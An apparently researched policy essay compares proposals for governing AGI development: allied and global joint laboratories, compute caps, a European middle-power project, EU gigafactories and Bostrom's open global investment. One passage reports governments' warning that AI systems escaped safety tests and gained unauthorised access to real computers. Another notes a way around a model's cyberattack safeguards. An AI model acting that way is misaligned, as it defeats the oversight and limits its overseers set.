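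Under Belfield's proposal, chip companies would sell their best products to the partnership first, and eventually perhaps only to the partnership. Other developers could buy those chips once a newer generation had arrived. The proposal would not ban them from training frontier models, but they would have little use for that freedom without the newest chips. Belfield acknowledges that the arrangement could reduce the number of frontier projects from perhaps four to one, and calls for supervision by Congress and the courts.

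The lack of votes is a greater weakness than Belfield acknowledges. Under his plan, the clusters would be in the United States, and American security agencies would guard them. Allies would have much less leverage once they had handed over their money, chips and expertise. Belfield himself cites a discouraging precedent, the Manhattan Project. Britain and Canada supplied research and scientists, but the United States kept them out of its decisions and denied them the bomb after the war. MacAskill's founders' rule would give allies something they could still use once AGI existed, provided the United States obeyed it.

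Belfield also ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The allied project comes first on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding a race and resisting misuse, second to a national project on security, and last on feasibility. The rankings are his own judgments, and the one for avoiding a race is open to challenge because the partnership would try to keep the best chips from China. Belfield argues that Beijing would still have less to fear from a group of countries than from one, since an American president could hardly persuade several allies to prepare a surprise attack in secret. He adds that the partnership could send China edited versions of its risk assessments and test results.

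### One laboratory for the whole world

Other proposals would open the project to nearly every country. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose a single laboratory as the only place where anyone may develop advanced AI. They argue that testing a finished model comes too late, because a dangerous system might improve rapidly during training. Governments would have to supervise the training itself, which would be easiest if it happened in one building.

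A worldwide moratorium would cover everyone outside the joint project. Each country that signed the treaty would order its cloud companies to block training runs above a set limit, and the signatories would check one another's enforcement. They would keep a register of AI chips and refuse to sell chips to countries that did not sign or broke the rules. Narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans or detect fraud, could continue.

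The suggested limit is 10²⁴ FLOP, a thousandth of the threshold in MacAskill's treaty. Belfield estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, released in 2023, so the limit is about a twentieth of that. The limit might have to fall over time, because better algorithms get more ability out of the same computing power. A moratorium this strict would have been hard to impose in 2023. By late 2026 it would have to reverse years of work, and it would not remove the models whose weights Chinese companies have already published.

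The laboratory's researchers would first try to build systems as capable as GPT-4 whose safety they could prove. If they succeeded, they would slowly move on to more capable systems; otherwise, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. The first products would be narrow scientific systems that might, for example, find a cure for cancer. The laboratory could share such discoveries with every member at almost no extra cost. General-purpose systems would follow only if the narrow ones proved safe.

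This approach is more patient than either of the American-led plans, and is possible only because the project would have no competitors. Its drawback is a lack of variety. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that many separate research groups would probably make faster progress on safety. They suggest a network of up to nine laboratories as an alternative, though each extra site would be harder to secure.

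Security would be strict. The laboratory would be in a neutral place, perhaps Singapore, with no connection to the internet. Its researchers would undergo background checks and could go to prison for revealing secrets. The proposal cites the Manhattan Project, which had 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that such a project can keep its secrets, but it is a poor example because Soviet spies learned so much from it.

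Open membership makes secrecy even harder. Hausenloy and colleagues therefore propose letting all countries join the moratorium and share the benefits, but admitting only a carefully chosen group to the most sensitive research. This seems sensible, but it brings back some of the inequality that the project was supposed to remove, because most members would have given up advanced AI in exchange for a promised share of the benefits from a laboratory they could not enter. Hausenloy and colleagues set political feasibility aside, except to suggest that the United States and a few other countries could first adopt their own moratoriums.

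### What people mean by a "CERN for AI"

*Taking control* (Miotti, 2025), a later paper by one of the three who proposed MAGIC, gives the consortium more power. The consortium would enforce the limits on training and maintain an emergency system that could halt a training run or withdraw a model from use. Officials would practise with regular drills. The same organisation would police every AI developer and run the only laboratory exempt from the strictest rule. It is not obvious who would use the emergency system if the consortium's own laboratory became the danger.

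Miotti calls this a "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva whose member countries jointly pay for machines that none of them would want to buy alone. Others use the phrase for quite different institutions. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, means a civilian project that pools the resources of many countries and companies, possibly at several sites. It would become the leading developer over time, with no worldwide ban at the start. Belfield mentions that in 2024 the European Commission was reportedly considering proposals, inspired by CERN, for €100 billion of AI research.

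Brundage wants the members to build secure chips and data centres before they pool what they know about making AI more capable, because otherwise thieves could take the combined knowledge of all the leading developers. Next they would work together on safety and agree on a plan for going beyond human intelligence, before building such systems and distributing versions of them around the world. His main reason for merging the developers is that good security and safety engineers are scarce and spread across companies. The best engineer helps only one company, which may not be the one with the most dangerous model.

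He acknowledges that the phrase "CERN for AI" leaves much undecided, including who the project's members would be, how they would make decisions, whether the project would replace private developers and who could sell the results. He is unsure whether he wants to keep using the phrase. A politician who supports a "CERN for AI" could be endorsing anything from a shared research centre to a world monopoly.

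Belfield points out that large scientific collaborations can include rival countries because their work has little military value. That is true of CERN, but frontier AI can help with cyberattacks and weapons research, so the members of a joint project would have to worry about what knowledge and technology their partners took home.

Some institutions modelled on CERN would avoid this problem because they would not need to build AGI. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes a safety project that would give leading researchers computing power and access to advanced models so that they could study the dangers. The project would depend on companies for that access, though, and might draw safety researchers away from the laboratories where they are most useful.

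Ho and colleagues also propose a "Frontier AI Collaborative", a partnership of governments and companies that would help poorer countries use advanced AI. They compare it to Gavi, the international vaccine alliance. The Collaborative might develop frontier systems suited to those countries' needs or only distribute them. It would have no monopoly, but it could offer access to its systems as a reward to countries that accept international safety rules.

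They see two main obstacles. The more useful a general-purpose system is, the more harm someone could do with it, so the Collaborative could not distribute its best models freely. Many of the countries it wanted to help would also lack the electricity, internet connections and trained staff to benefit from them. Neither obstacle would be smaller if governments trained the models themselves.

### Whether China should take part

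A worldwide moratorium could hardly work without China. Its best developers are six or seven months behind the Americans, so if they carried on while everyone else stopped, they could take the lead within a year. China would also have less reason to sabotage a project it partly owned. Its companies are short of chips, so a share in a well-supplied laboratory might appeal to them. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that the United States and China could champion MAGIC together. Even Forethought, which prefers a coalition of democracies, counts China's likely absence from it as a disadvantage, because excluding China could lead to a race or a war.

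Belfield thinks a joint project with China is "neither feasible nor desirable" because the risk of espionage would be too high. A member country with researchers in the laboratory would learn its methods without stealing anything, and could use them at home if the partnership collapsed. MacAskill thinks a project under the United Nations would make more concessions to authoritarian governments and might stall whenever the Security Council disagreed.

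His compromise is to invite China as an ordinary investor, because he presumes that the United States would not accept it as a founder. Even if China bought the entire 23 percent, it would not have the third of the votes needed to block a major decision. In return, it would have to submit its own largest training runs to an organisation in which the United States had a majority. China seems very unlikely to accept this while its companies are only months behind, though it might reconsider if the gap became very large.

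MAGIC separates the moratorium from the laboratory, which suggests a more plausible role for China. It could accept the same training limit as the United States, with inspectors in both countries, without sending researchers to the laboratory. That would protect the laboratory's methods, but China would need convincing evidence that the laboratory was not building weapons for the countries that ran it. Such an agreement would depend much more on inspection than on joint development, and the two governments could set up the inspections without the laboratory.

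### A joint project as the way out of a moratorium

MAGIC would combine the laboratory and the moratorium from the start. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) instead considers having governments first cap the computing power anyone may use to train a model and later decide when to raise the cap. He assumes that China and the members of NATO would sign. One possible condition for raising the cap is that a global project exists, which could then exceed the original limit while everyone else stayed under it.

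Companies claim they would like to slow down and spend more on safety but cannot while their competitors press ahead. A single project could choose its own pace. The condition is also easy to verify, unlike a vague requirement that AI be "safe enough".

But creating a project would not show that the danger had passed, because its members would still have to decide when to proceed. Finke also doubts that governments would create it. They would need to cooperate on a perhaps unprecedented scale, and the result might be an organisation more powerful than any one of them. A cap set to last until such a project existed might therefore stay in place far longer than anyone intended. If the agreement required a particular country to take part, that country could keep the cap in place for everyone by staying out.

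Finke ultimately recommends a five-year cap instead, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. Those conditions would have to address AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe damage to society. If governments could not agree on them in time, they could extend the cap by two years or let it end. A country could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about the shortest time in which a large data centre has been built so far. A joint project could still emerge, but the arrangement would not depend on one.

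### What governments asked for in September 2026

On 22 September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission called for tighter control of frontier AI, as Stanciuc reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). They included German chancellor Friedrich Merz, Canadian prime minister Mark Carney, and the prime ministers of Australia, Spain, the Netherlands and Singapore. The group warned that AI systems had recently escaped safety tests and gained unauthorised access to real computers.

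The statement calls on companies to test models before release and to give qualified outside experts enough access to judge the risks. It calls on governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to consider a new international body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene countries when AI passes agreed thresholds. This body would resemble the policing half of Miotti's consortium, without the laboratory. None of the requests Stanciuc describes involves building AI jointly.

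The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. MAGIC therefore lacks the support of the United States and China, the two countries that might have championed it, even for the much easier task of oversight. The allied plans have only slightly more support. At least four of MacAskill's nine founders signed (Canada, Australia, Germany and the Netherlands), but the United States, Britain and Japan did not.

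A refusal to sign is only weak evidence against a joint project, since a government could dislike outside supervision and still want to lead a coalition. MacAskill's plan fits that preference because it gives the United States a majority. But the United States has so far shown little interest in sharing control of frontier AI. Its partnership with Japan under the Genesis Mission is the nearest thing to an allied project, though it is a science programme.

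Britain may provide the next opportunity. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in the week of the statement that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during the country's coming presidency of the G20, which includes both the United States and China. An agreement on testing and inspection would be far less ambitious than a shared laboratory, but MacAskill's treaty and MAGIC would both need inspectors who could tell whether a member was secretly training a frontier model.

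## The case for a project of middle powers without the United States

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreigners from using its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Customers in allied countries had no access to either for nearly three weeks. Supporters of a middle-power project see this as evidence that an ally can lose access to American AI within hours.

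### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order applied to foreigners inside and outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use in cyberattacks. The company considered the weakness minor and said other public models could find the same software flaws, but this is only the company's account.

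A law firm's note, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (Mondaq, 2026), says the controls on these models were the first known case of the United States using export controls on a particular frontier model. The government let some "trusted" American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models four days later, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. OpenAI also limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request.

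Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, responded within days in *The Moonshot* (Leicht 2026). He writes that the government shut Fable 5 down, though strictly it only barred foreigners from using the model, and Anthropic then cut off everyone else. He mainly argues that the government was worried about cybersecurity at home and used export controls because they were the strongest tool available at short notice. In his view, allies lost access as a side effect that nobody in Washington had seriously considered. The order in which access returned supports him better than the shutdown itself, because Americans also lost the models at first, but some got Mythos 5 back before any ally did.

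### Leicht's argument

Leicht makes a conditional argument for a middle-power project, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The best AI systems will give their owners a decisive economic and military advantage.
2. The United States controls those systems and cannot be trusted to keep sharing them.
3. A country without a frontier system of its own will therefore be at the mercy of those who have one.
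4. No middle power can afford to build one alone, or resist American pressure alone.

Middle powers should therefore build AGI together. In an interview that Reed summarised, Leicht gave examples of how a country could be at another's mercy. A dominant power might want a weaker country's land, a military base or some natural resource, and the weaker country would have little economic leverage to refuse.

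Leicht thinks people dispute only the argument's premises, not its logic, and he has doubts about the premises himself. The most advanced models may not matter so much, in which case slightly older ones would be enough. The United States may prove more reliable than it looked in June, or a different technical approach may let others catch up. He still considers access deals with the Americans the best route to a good outcome, but believes the evidence for the bad scenario is growing.

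He rejects the cheaper option of a "fast-follower", a developer that stays some months behind the leaders, as Mistral in France and several Chinese companies have tried to do. If the US government withholds the best models, a follower can no longer study them or train on their outputs, and being second would give little protection against whoever is first. If the US government does not withhold them, buying access would be cheaper than building a follower.

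This leaves out the case that occurred, in which the United States withheld two models for less than three weeks and then restored access. A fast-follower's model would have been a useful substitute during those weeks, as would a Chinese model with published weights or Opus 4.8. If future interruptions are similar, middle powers need a good backup much more than they need a frontier model. Leicht's argument, however, requires a lasting lockout from systems that determine who holds power.

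### Who would join

Leicht wants a coalition of liberal democracies because it would be large enough to fund the project and similar enough in outlook to stay united. The European Union would be the obvious starting point. It has the largest economy and public budgets of the possible members, but no frontier laboratory and too few chips to train a frontier model. Canada has technical talent, and both Canada and Australia could host data centres. He thinks these three could form a coalition at short notice, perhaps in cooperation with Norway, Switzerland and New Zealand.

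Britain would bring researchers and a capable civil service, while Japan and South Korea would bring money and important parts of the chip supply chain. But Leicht doubts that any of the three would reliably join, because they need American security guarantees and Washington could offer members attractive deals to leave. He would keep an invitation open to them, though latecomers would pay more to enter, because relations with the United States can sour quickly, as Canada has found. South Korea has another reason to stay out, since its government is already backing a massive effort to build a domestic AI industry (Fortune, 2026).

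Other countries could contribute money in return for guaranteed access to the models, but they would not get full voting rights. Leicht says little about how the core members would vote. Voting rules matter less here than in MacAskill's plan because no member would dominate as the United States would there, but the European Union would still be far larger than Canada and Australia combined.

The idea of such a coalition predates the Fable order. Tan, Jackson and colleagues (2025) were already worried in *Airbus for AI* that a few American and Chinese companies dominated the frontier. According to the University of Oxford, Charles Martinet led work on a memo that also urged mid-sized economies to develop frontier AI together. Leicht adds an estimate of what it would cost.

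### What it would cost and how long it would take

Leicht estimates that the project would cost about $500 billion over four years. He is no expert on chips or data centres, and says his figures for them could be far off, though probably within the right order of magnitude. The main items are:

| Item | Cost over four years |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips, in data centres | $275–300 billion |
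| Payments to soften political opposition | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Rented computing power and existing public supercomputers | $25 billion |
| Buying about half of the middle powers' AI industry | $25 billion |
| Electricity, power stations and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| Use of other developers' AI agents | $3 billion |
| **Total** | **$486–511 billion** |

The three million chips are Leicht's guess at what one large American developer already plans to install. Running them would take five to six gigawatts of power. The project would need less computing power for inference because it would have few customers at first, but Leicht expects it to use more for research. The saving on inference could be modest, since most of a frontier developer's computing power probably goes to other work.

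Some of the smaller figures are doubtful. Leicht allows $10 billion for about 150 senior researchers at $5–8 million a year each. Even at the top rate, four years of their pay comes to

150 × $8 million × 4 = $4.8 billion

The difference is only about 1 percent of the total. A more important uncertainty is the $80 billion that he calls "effectively a package of bribes". It would pay for cheaper electricity, compensation for towns that host data centres, and dividends for people the project harms. He compares it with the hundreds of billions that governments spent to protect voters from covid and high energy prices. But those crises had already hit voters, whereas the threat from American AI is still hypothetical to most of them.

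The organisation would operate like a private company, under a small group of founders with a strong record in AI research. Leicht thinks top researchers no longer believe in brands such as Mistral and Cohere, so the organisation would absorb those companies' teams without keeping their management structures. Each government would appoint a senior "project czar" to represent its interests and explain the project at home. Governments would own most of the company and could sell part of it, but not too early, so a government that left would lose its investment. They would pay for the project and set its goal, while the founders decided how to reach it.

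Leicht expects the project's first model to come within months of the first data centres opening and to be a few months behind the frontier. If all goes well, the project could release a frontier model about two years after its launch, or in early 2029 if it launches in early 2027.

That timetable is hard to reconcile with the claim that frontier AI will decide who holds power. The claim is most plausible if progress is as explosive as Aschenbrenner predicts, but then the Americans might get too far ahead to catch in those two years, before the coalition released anything. With slower progress, the coalition would have time to catch up but would also lose less by remaining a customer. Leicht's project makes most sense if progress falls between these cases, so that frontier AI is valuable enough to justify spending $500 billion and the coalition can still catch up.

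### Dependence on the country it is meant to escape

The project would need American chips from the start, American AI agents to write code until it had its own, and former employees of American laboratories, who would bring their methods. If the United States can use export controls to cut off access to a finished model, it can surely use them to cut off the chips needed to build a rival model. Leicht considers this the hardest part of getting the computing power.

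Leicht proposes a "coercion shield". If the US government stopped chip sales, the coalition would withhold things that American chip companies need, above all ASML's chipmaking machines. Nvidia would then have a strong interest in lobbying the government to let the sales continue. The coalition would ask only to go on buying chips, a fairly modest demand. Leicht thinks the Americans might tolerate a project they did not take seriously if opposing it would disrupt their own supply.

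This is clever, but the threat would be weaker without South Korea, whose memory chips Leicht would like to include but which he does not expect to join. The threat would also become less reliable as the project advanced. Washington might ignore a laboratory that was two years behind, but, as Leicht acknowledges, American intelligence agencies would probably not ignore one that was about to catch up. The United States could also retaliate through trade or defence. By then, the coalition would have used its best bargaining tool to protect one project and would have little left to offer in negotiations over access to American models.

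Replying to Leicht in *The Future's Not Set*, guywj proposes using the same supply-chain leverage to bargain for access first. guywj also suggests that AI might split into many specialised models, which could make an enormous investment in frontier general-purpose models an expensive mistake.

Leicht knows how unlikely his plan is. He writes that some readers will take it as a plan and others as a reductio ad absurdum, showing that the idea fails because of what it would require. He doesn't quite choose between the two. He predicts that "none of this will happen", but ends by asking whether truly serious governments would not launch the project anyway. The essay is therefore better evidence of what a middle-power project would require than of anyone's readiness to start one.

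### Carney's alliance of middle powers

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, is the best-known political advocate of cooperation among middle powers. In a speech at Davos in January 2026, he urged them to act together, arguing that a country that negotiates alone with a dominant power negotiates from weakness. Canada signed a Sovereign Technology Alliance with Germany the following month. In June, it published a new AI strategy and said it wanted to pool resources with other countries so that none of them had to rely on the United States or China. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, believes that Canada and European countries need each other to reach the scale needed to compete.

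The German alliance aims to reduce "strategic technology dependencies", a much looser goal than building a frontier model. Companies have taken more concrete steps. In April, Canada's Cohere agreed to buy Germany's Aleph Alpha, forming the kind of cross-border developer that Leicht's project might absorb. ASML led a $2 billion funding round that valued Mistral at $14 billion, according to Fortune. Both deals are private, and the Mistral round would cover less than 1 percent of Leicht's budget.

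### The European Future AI Initiative

The European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) is the nearest thing to a joint laboratory of middle powers. France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg launched it with the European Commission in Paris on 2 December 2026. The Élysée's announcement, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), describes a pool of public computing power and private investment.

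EFAI will have two parts, a consortium and a laboratory, according to the news site Libnanews. The governments are preparing the consortium to pool their computing capacity, under a European legal form for shared digital infrastructure, and other states can join it later. The consortium will own shares in the laboratory, a non-profit company that will hire researchers, choose projects and divide the computing time among them. This separation should keep ministers out of day-to-day research decisions. A committee of researchers and entrepreneurs will help to choose the laboratory's leaders and its first lines of research.

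The first phase is supposed to bring together resources worth more than €1 billion. Private partners have pledged €800 million of this over five years, in money, computing time and engineering help. Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży* attributes the whole pledge to two companies, the American chipmaker AMD and Schwarz Digits, the computing arm of a German retail group. Libnanews lists them only as two of the founding partners. Either way, governments will own the laboratory, but companies will provide most of the announced resources, and one of the main contributors is American.

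The seven governments are also studying whether to provide 100 million GPU-hours a year for five years on public machines. That equals about 11,400 chips running continuously, compared with the three million in Leicht's plan. What the laboratory could train would depend on the type of chip and how many it could use together for a single experiment.

EFAI's founders want to look beyond the language models that American companies build and study new methods of machine learning, simulation, AI tools for science and models of the physical world, which might, for example, predict how a scene will change after a robot moves an object. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* describes EFAI as a laboratory for frontier models, but it is not an AGI project. The announced research is meant to find an alternative to the American approach, and it includes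 no commitment to match American companies' language models.

The case for such a laboratory is reasonable, because it would support work that is too expensive for a university team and too far from a product for most investors. Poland's deputy digital minister, Dariusz Standerski, wants Europe to make the next breakthroughs in AI, not merely use them. But Leicht thinks a search for new approaches is unlikely to succeed and should be part of a larger portfolio. He thinks that if a new approach exists, an American developer with far more chips and researchers would probably find it first.

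According to Libnanews, EFAI's launch announcement does not specify how much each company will contribute, how much of that will be cash, or which countries and sites will supply the computing time. The founders promise open science but also expect new companies to commercialise some results, and they have not yet settled the licences for results and model weights, which will determine what outsiders can reuse. The laboratory still needs a director, and the governments still have to set up both legal bodies. They plan to start operations and name more contributors in the second quarter of 2027.

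EFAI seems to have grown out of the European Commission's earlier Frontier AI Initiative. The think tank Centre for Future Generations praised that plan's goal of developing "models that push the frontiers of AI" and its openness to partners outside Europe. The initiative was also to be a non-profit laboratory, whose early interests included AI agents and models of the physical world, according to MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning*. In June, Leicht had already cited the initiative as an example of how the Commission waters down good ideas. At current exchange rates, the budget he proposes is more than 400 times EFAI's €1 billion.

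### The EU's AI gigafactories

Europe is spending far more on shared computing infrastructure than on a shared laboratory. On 30 July 2026, the Commission invited bids for up to seven "AI gigafactories", large data centres for training and running AI models. The EU and national governments will provide up to €10 billion, and the Commission hopes for at least €20 billion more from private investors, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*. Eighteen member states have agreed to buy computing time from the gigafactories jointly with EuroHPC, the EU body responsible for shared supercomputers.

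The money comes in two phases. Up to four smaller projects can each receive €500 million from the EU, and up to three larger ones €1 billion each:

4 × €500 million + 3 × €1 billion = €5 billion

National governments must match this, bringing the total to €10 billion. By the second phase, each smaller site must have at least three times as many advanced chips as Europe's most powerful existing AI centre, and each larger site at least four times as many, according to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*.

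The original plan was for sites with about 100,000 chips, roughly four times as many as in the AI centres then under construction, according to European Office of Cyprus' *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment*. If the most powerful existing centre has about 25,000 chips, seven gigafactories of the minimum size would have

4 × 75,000 + 3 × 100,000 = 600,000 chips

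That is a fifth of what Leicht thinks a frontier project needs. The gigafactories would also have many users. *EU launches tender for up to 7 AI gigafactories* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that start-ups, industrial companies, universities and public authorities are all supposed to have access. A middle-power project could take over the sites, much as Leicht proposes to take over existing supercomputers, but it would have to displace those users. The chips would still be largely American. The Commission has signed letters of intent with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm to secure the hardware, following a trade deal with the United States.

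Bidding closed on 12 November, and the Commission expects to choose the winners by early 2027. Each site should open within 18 months of signing its contract, so most are unlikely to open before 2028. A smaller machine is already on order. *Europe has ordered a €388M AI supercomputer from its own state-owned champion* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that EuroHPC and six countries are funding LUMI-AI, a €388 million supercomputer in Finland. The French state-owned company Bull will build it with AMD chips.

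At the Paris summit that launched EFAI, Mistral and ASML agreed to develop European computing capacity for advanced models, and 80 companies presented projects worth more than €3 billion in total, according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026). The Commission is preparing a fund to buy shares in European technology companies. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, said at the summit that the United States and China had both restricted access to advanced technology over the past year. She concluded, more narrowly than Leicht, that Europe should invest where its dependence is most dangerous.

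The Washington think tank Brookings also favours a narrower effort, in which middle powers concentrate on critical and regulated uses, where security and legal control matter more than cost. It expects five American technology companies to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, over five times the yearly average in Leicht's budget, and doubts that any middle-power coalition could spend nearly as much.

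## The case for leaving development to companies

Companies already have the chips, researchers and investors that a government project would have to assemble. If governments left AGI to them, someone would still have to decide what the companies may build, who profits from it, and how countries without a developer get access. The philosopher Nick Bostrom addresses these questions in detail in a proposal he calls "open global investment".

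### Bostrom's open global investment

Under Bostrom's model, one or more companies develop AGI, and people and governments everywhere can buy their shares. Even America's rivals could invest, perhaps up to a limit of 20 percent per country. He thinks the world is already fairly close to this, since Google's parent company and Meta trade on the stock market. Nationalisation would move the world further from his model, so his proposal is partly an argument against it.

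His main example is AGI Corp, an imaginary American company with three classes of shares. All three earn a share of the profits, but a class A share carries one vote, a class B share 10 and a class C share 1,000. Anyone could buy class A shares, while classes B and C might be open only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. Some class C shares could go to founders.

Bostrom offers these numbers only as an illustration, but they show how far profit and control can come apart. Suppose 1 percent of the shares are class C and the rest are class A. The owners of the class C shares then have

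1,000 ÷ (1,000 + 99) = 91 percent

of the votes. Bostrom would like both profits and votes to be widely spread. A company could still sell shares to the whole world and leave nearly all the control with its founders.

He would also strengthen the company's governance. Its board would meet more often than most and have its own resources for internal oversight. The company could be a public benefit corporation, a legal form that gives directors more freedom to put a stated mission ahead of profit. Ideally, charities meant to benefit all of humanity would own a significant part of it.

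The host government would set the rules, and could block a dangerous product, halt work on more advanced models until the company met safety standards, and vet technical staff. Bostrom calls this a "dual veto", because a risky model would need the consent of both the company and the government, whereas one built in a state laboratory would need only the government's. Ordinary regulation might be too slow if AI improved very quickly, so he suggests regular meetings with a government task force or officials stationed inside the company. At the extreme, the company and the government could form a public-private partnership, which might amount to a government-led project.

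Finally, investors would need protection from expropriation. The United States would promise not to nationalise the company, single it out for punitive taxes or force foreigners to sell, ideally in laws and treaties. The company could also keep some data centres and model weights abroad. A more unusual option would be for foreign governments to hold cryptographic keys and use them to send regular signals to the American data centres, which would shut down if too few arrived. If nine countries held keys and the data centres needed at least four signals, six countries would have to withhold theirs to force a shutdown.

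Bostrom does not say whether there should be one such company or several. If AGI is much like earlier technologies, competition should bring faster progress and lower prices. If it is dangerous enough that a developer may need to pause, close competitors are a problem, and the government could help one company get ahead by letting it buy its rivals or by restricting their access to chips.

### Why he prefers shares to a treaty

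In *Open Global Investment*, a summary of the debate, Algon (2025) estimates that Bostrom's model would take months to set up and the alternatives years. That difference matters most if AGI is near. The model uses corporate law and stock markets, which already exist, whereas governments would have to negotiate an AGI equivalent of CERN or Intelsat. The model also needs no large public budget, and the people who run AI companies would dislike it less than a government takeover.

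Bostrom objects to each rival model for a different reason. A Manhattan Project would exclude every country but one and give the security services control of AGI. A CERN would employ people from many countries, some perhaps with diplomatic protection, which would make it hard to keep secrets. Intelsat is closer to what he wants, because its members invested money and earned a return, but only governments could invest. He would like private investors too, because rich and influential owners would have a personal reason to defend the company against seizure. Multinational companies do something similar when they take on prominent local families as partners in countries with weak courts.

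He concedes that other governments might still prefer an Intelsat. An official partnership may seem more legitimate than a foreign company, and the United States would collect most of the tax on an American company's profits.

Bostrom also claims that his model is fairer than an American state project. He measures this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. If a fraction *p* of the world's people share something equally and everyone else gets nothing, the coefficient is 1 − *p*. Americans are 4.2 percent of the world's population, so even a perfectly democratic American project would score

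1 − 0.042 = 0.958

He estimates that worldwide share ownership scores between 0.90 and 0.92, which is slightly more equal.

This argument is weaker against an allied project. The United States and the European Union together have roughly 10 percent of the world's population. Equal shares among the citizens of a coalition that size would score 0.90, which matches the lower end of Bostrom's estimate. He also assumes that people would own AGI companies about as widely as they own shares in general, but founders, employees and early investors start with much of the stock.

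### Objections to his model

Many replies to the paper concern trust in the host government. One reader told Bostrom that President Trump had left the United States unable to guarantee anything, so foreign governments would never accept the plan. Bostrom answered that foreigners still buy many American assets, and that interest rates on 30-year government bonds are not especially high. He argued that if people still trust American property law but no longer trust other American promises, that is a reason to base the plan on property law.

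Bond markets are weak evidence that a government would leave an AGI company in private hands, because the government has good reasons to repay its debts and might have equally good reasons to seize the company. Bostrom notes that such a company could make enormous profits, become central to national security and get the blame for mass unemployment. Defence contractors protect themselves partly by putting factories in important political districts, but an AGI company would have few jobs to offer.

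The technical safeguards look even weaker. The US government would be unlikely to let foreign governments switch off machines that its military relied on, and officials who controlled the site could copy the weights, which fit on a portable drive. Keeping weights in several countries would also give spies more places to steal them from.

The government could stop foreigners from using a company's AI while leaving them their shares in the company and its profits, as the suspension of Fable 5 showed. Bostrom accepts that a host government might restrict sales for military reasons, and that China would probably continue its own projects even if it had invested heavily in American ones. He claims only that such investments might make rivals a little less desperate to win, which is plausible. A Chinese version of this arrangement would be more doubtful because, as Algon notes, Beijing limits foreign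 investment and keeps considerable control over domestic companies.

The other main objection is that shares go to people who already have capital. The richest 1 percent own almost half of the world's wealth, and Bostrom admits that people in poor countries would have very little influence. Governments, charities and religious organisations could buy shares for them, but he does not explain where the poorest would find the money. He replies that they would probably have even less say in an American state project or a privately held company.

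Late buyers would also miss much of the gain. According to Algon, the computer engineer Wei Dai objects that the model rewards founders and early investors for work that made a catastrophe more likely. In the exchange under Bostrom's paper, the person making this objection describes declining to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion. By the time of the exchange, the company was planning to raise money at a valuation of $170 billion. Bostrom replied that societies should be slow to punish people for investing under the rules of the time. He said governments could tax the winners more, for example by adding 10 percentage points on incomes above $1 trillion, but he would regard rates close to 100 percent as confiscation.

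Bostrom recommends the model partly because companies would accept it and governments would not have to pay for it. Another reader pointed out that the rules, taxes and public spending he adds to answer his critics reduce these advantages. He is probably right that companies would still prefer all this to nationalisation or closure, but many might fight it anyway.

Bostrom's model would help least if the world needed to stop building AGI for some years. He does not claim otherwise, because he thinks researchers are more likely to make AI safe than governments are to shut it down. But wide ownership could make a halt harder, because the influential investors he counts on to oppose expropriation would have just as much reason to oppose a long pause, which would lose them money.

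### The free-market objection to government control

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, wants less government involvement than Bostrom would allow. He opposes both "hard" nationalisation, in which the state owns the companies, and "soft" versions, in which it takes a minority stake or a share of the profits. In his view, both assume that AI is too important to leave to competition.

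Thierer sees the market as a process of discovery. Nobody knows in advance which technical approach or product will succeed, so many firms try different ones and customers choose between them. If the government owned part of the industry, officials would have to decide which firms to support, which methods to develop and which uses were socially valuable. They could easily choose badly, and competitors with better ideas might never get the chance to prove them.

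The same objection applies to Bostrom's single-company version. A government that kept chips from AGI Corp's competitors would be choosing the winner, even if people all over the world owned the shares.

Thierer also thinks the history of state control over communications technology shows a danger to free speech and freedom generally. People increasingly get information from AI systems, and a government that owned those systems could influence their answers about it. The government could also favour the company it had invested in when writing rules for the whole industry.

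He would deal with AI's problems through broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone. Liability law offers another way to discourage recklessness while leaving development to companies. A participant in the discussion of Bostrom's paper cites a formula by the economist Robin Hanson for damages when AI causes harm:

*D* = (*M* + *H*) × *Fᴺ*

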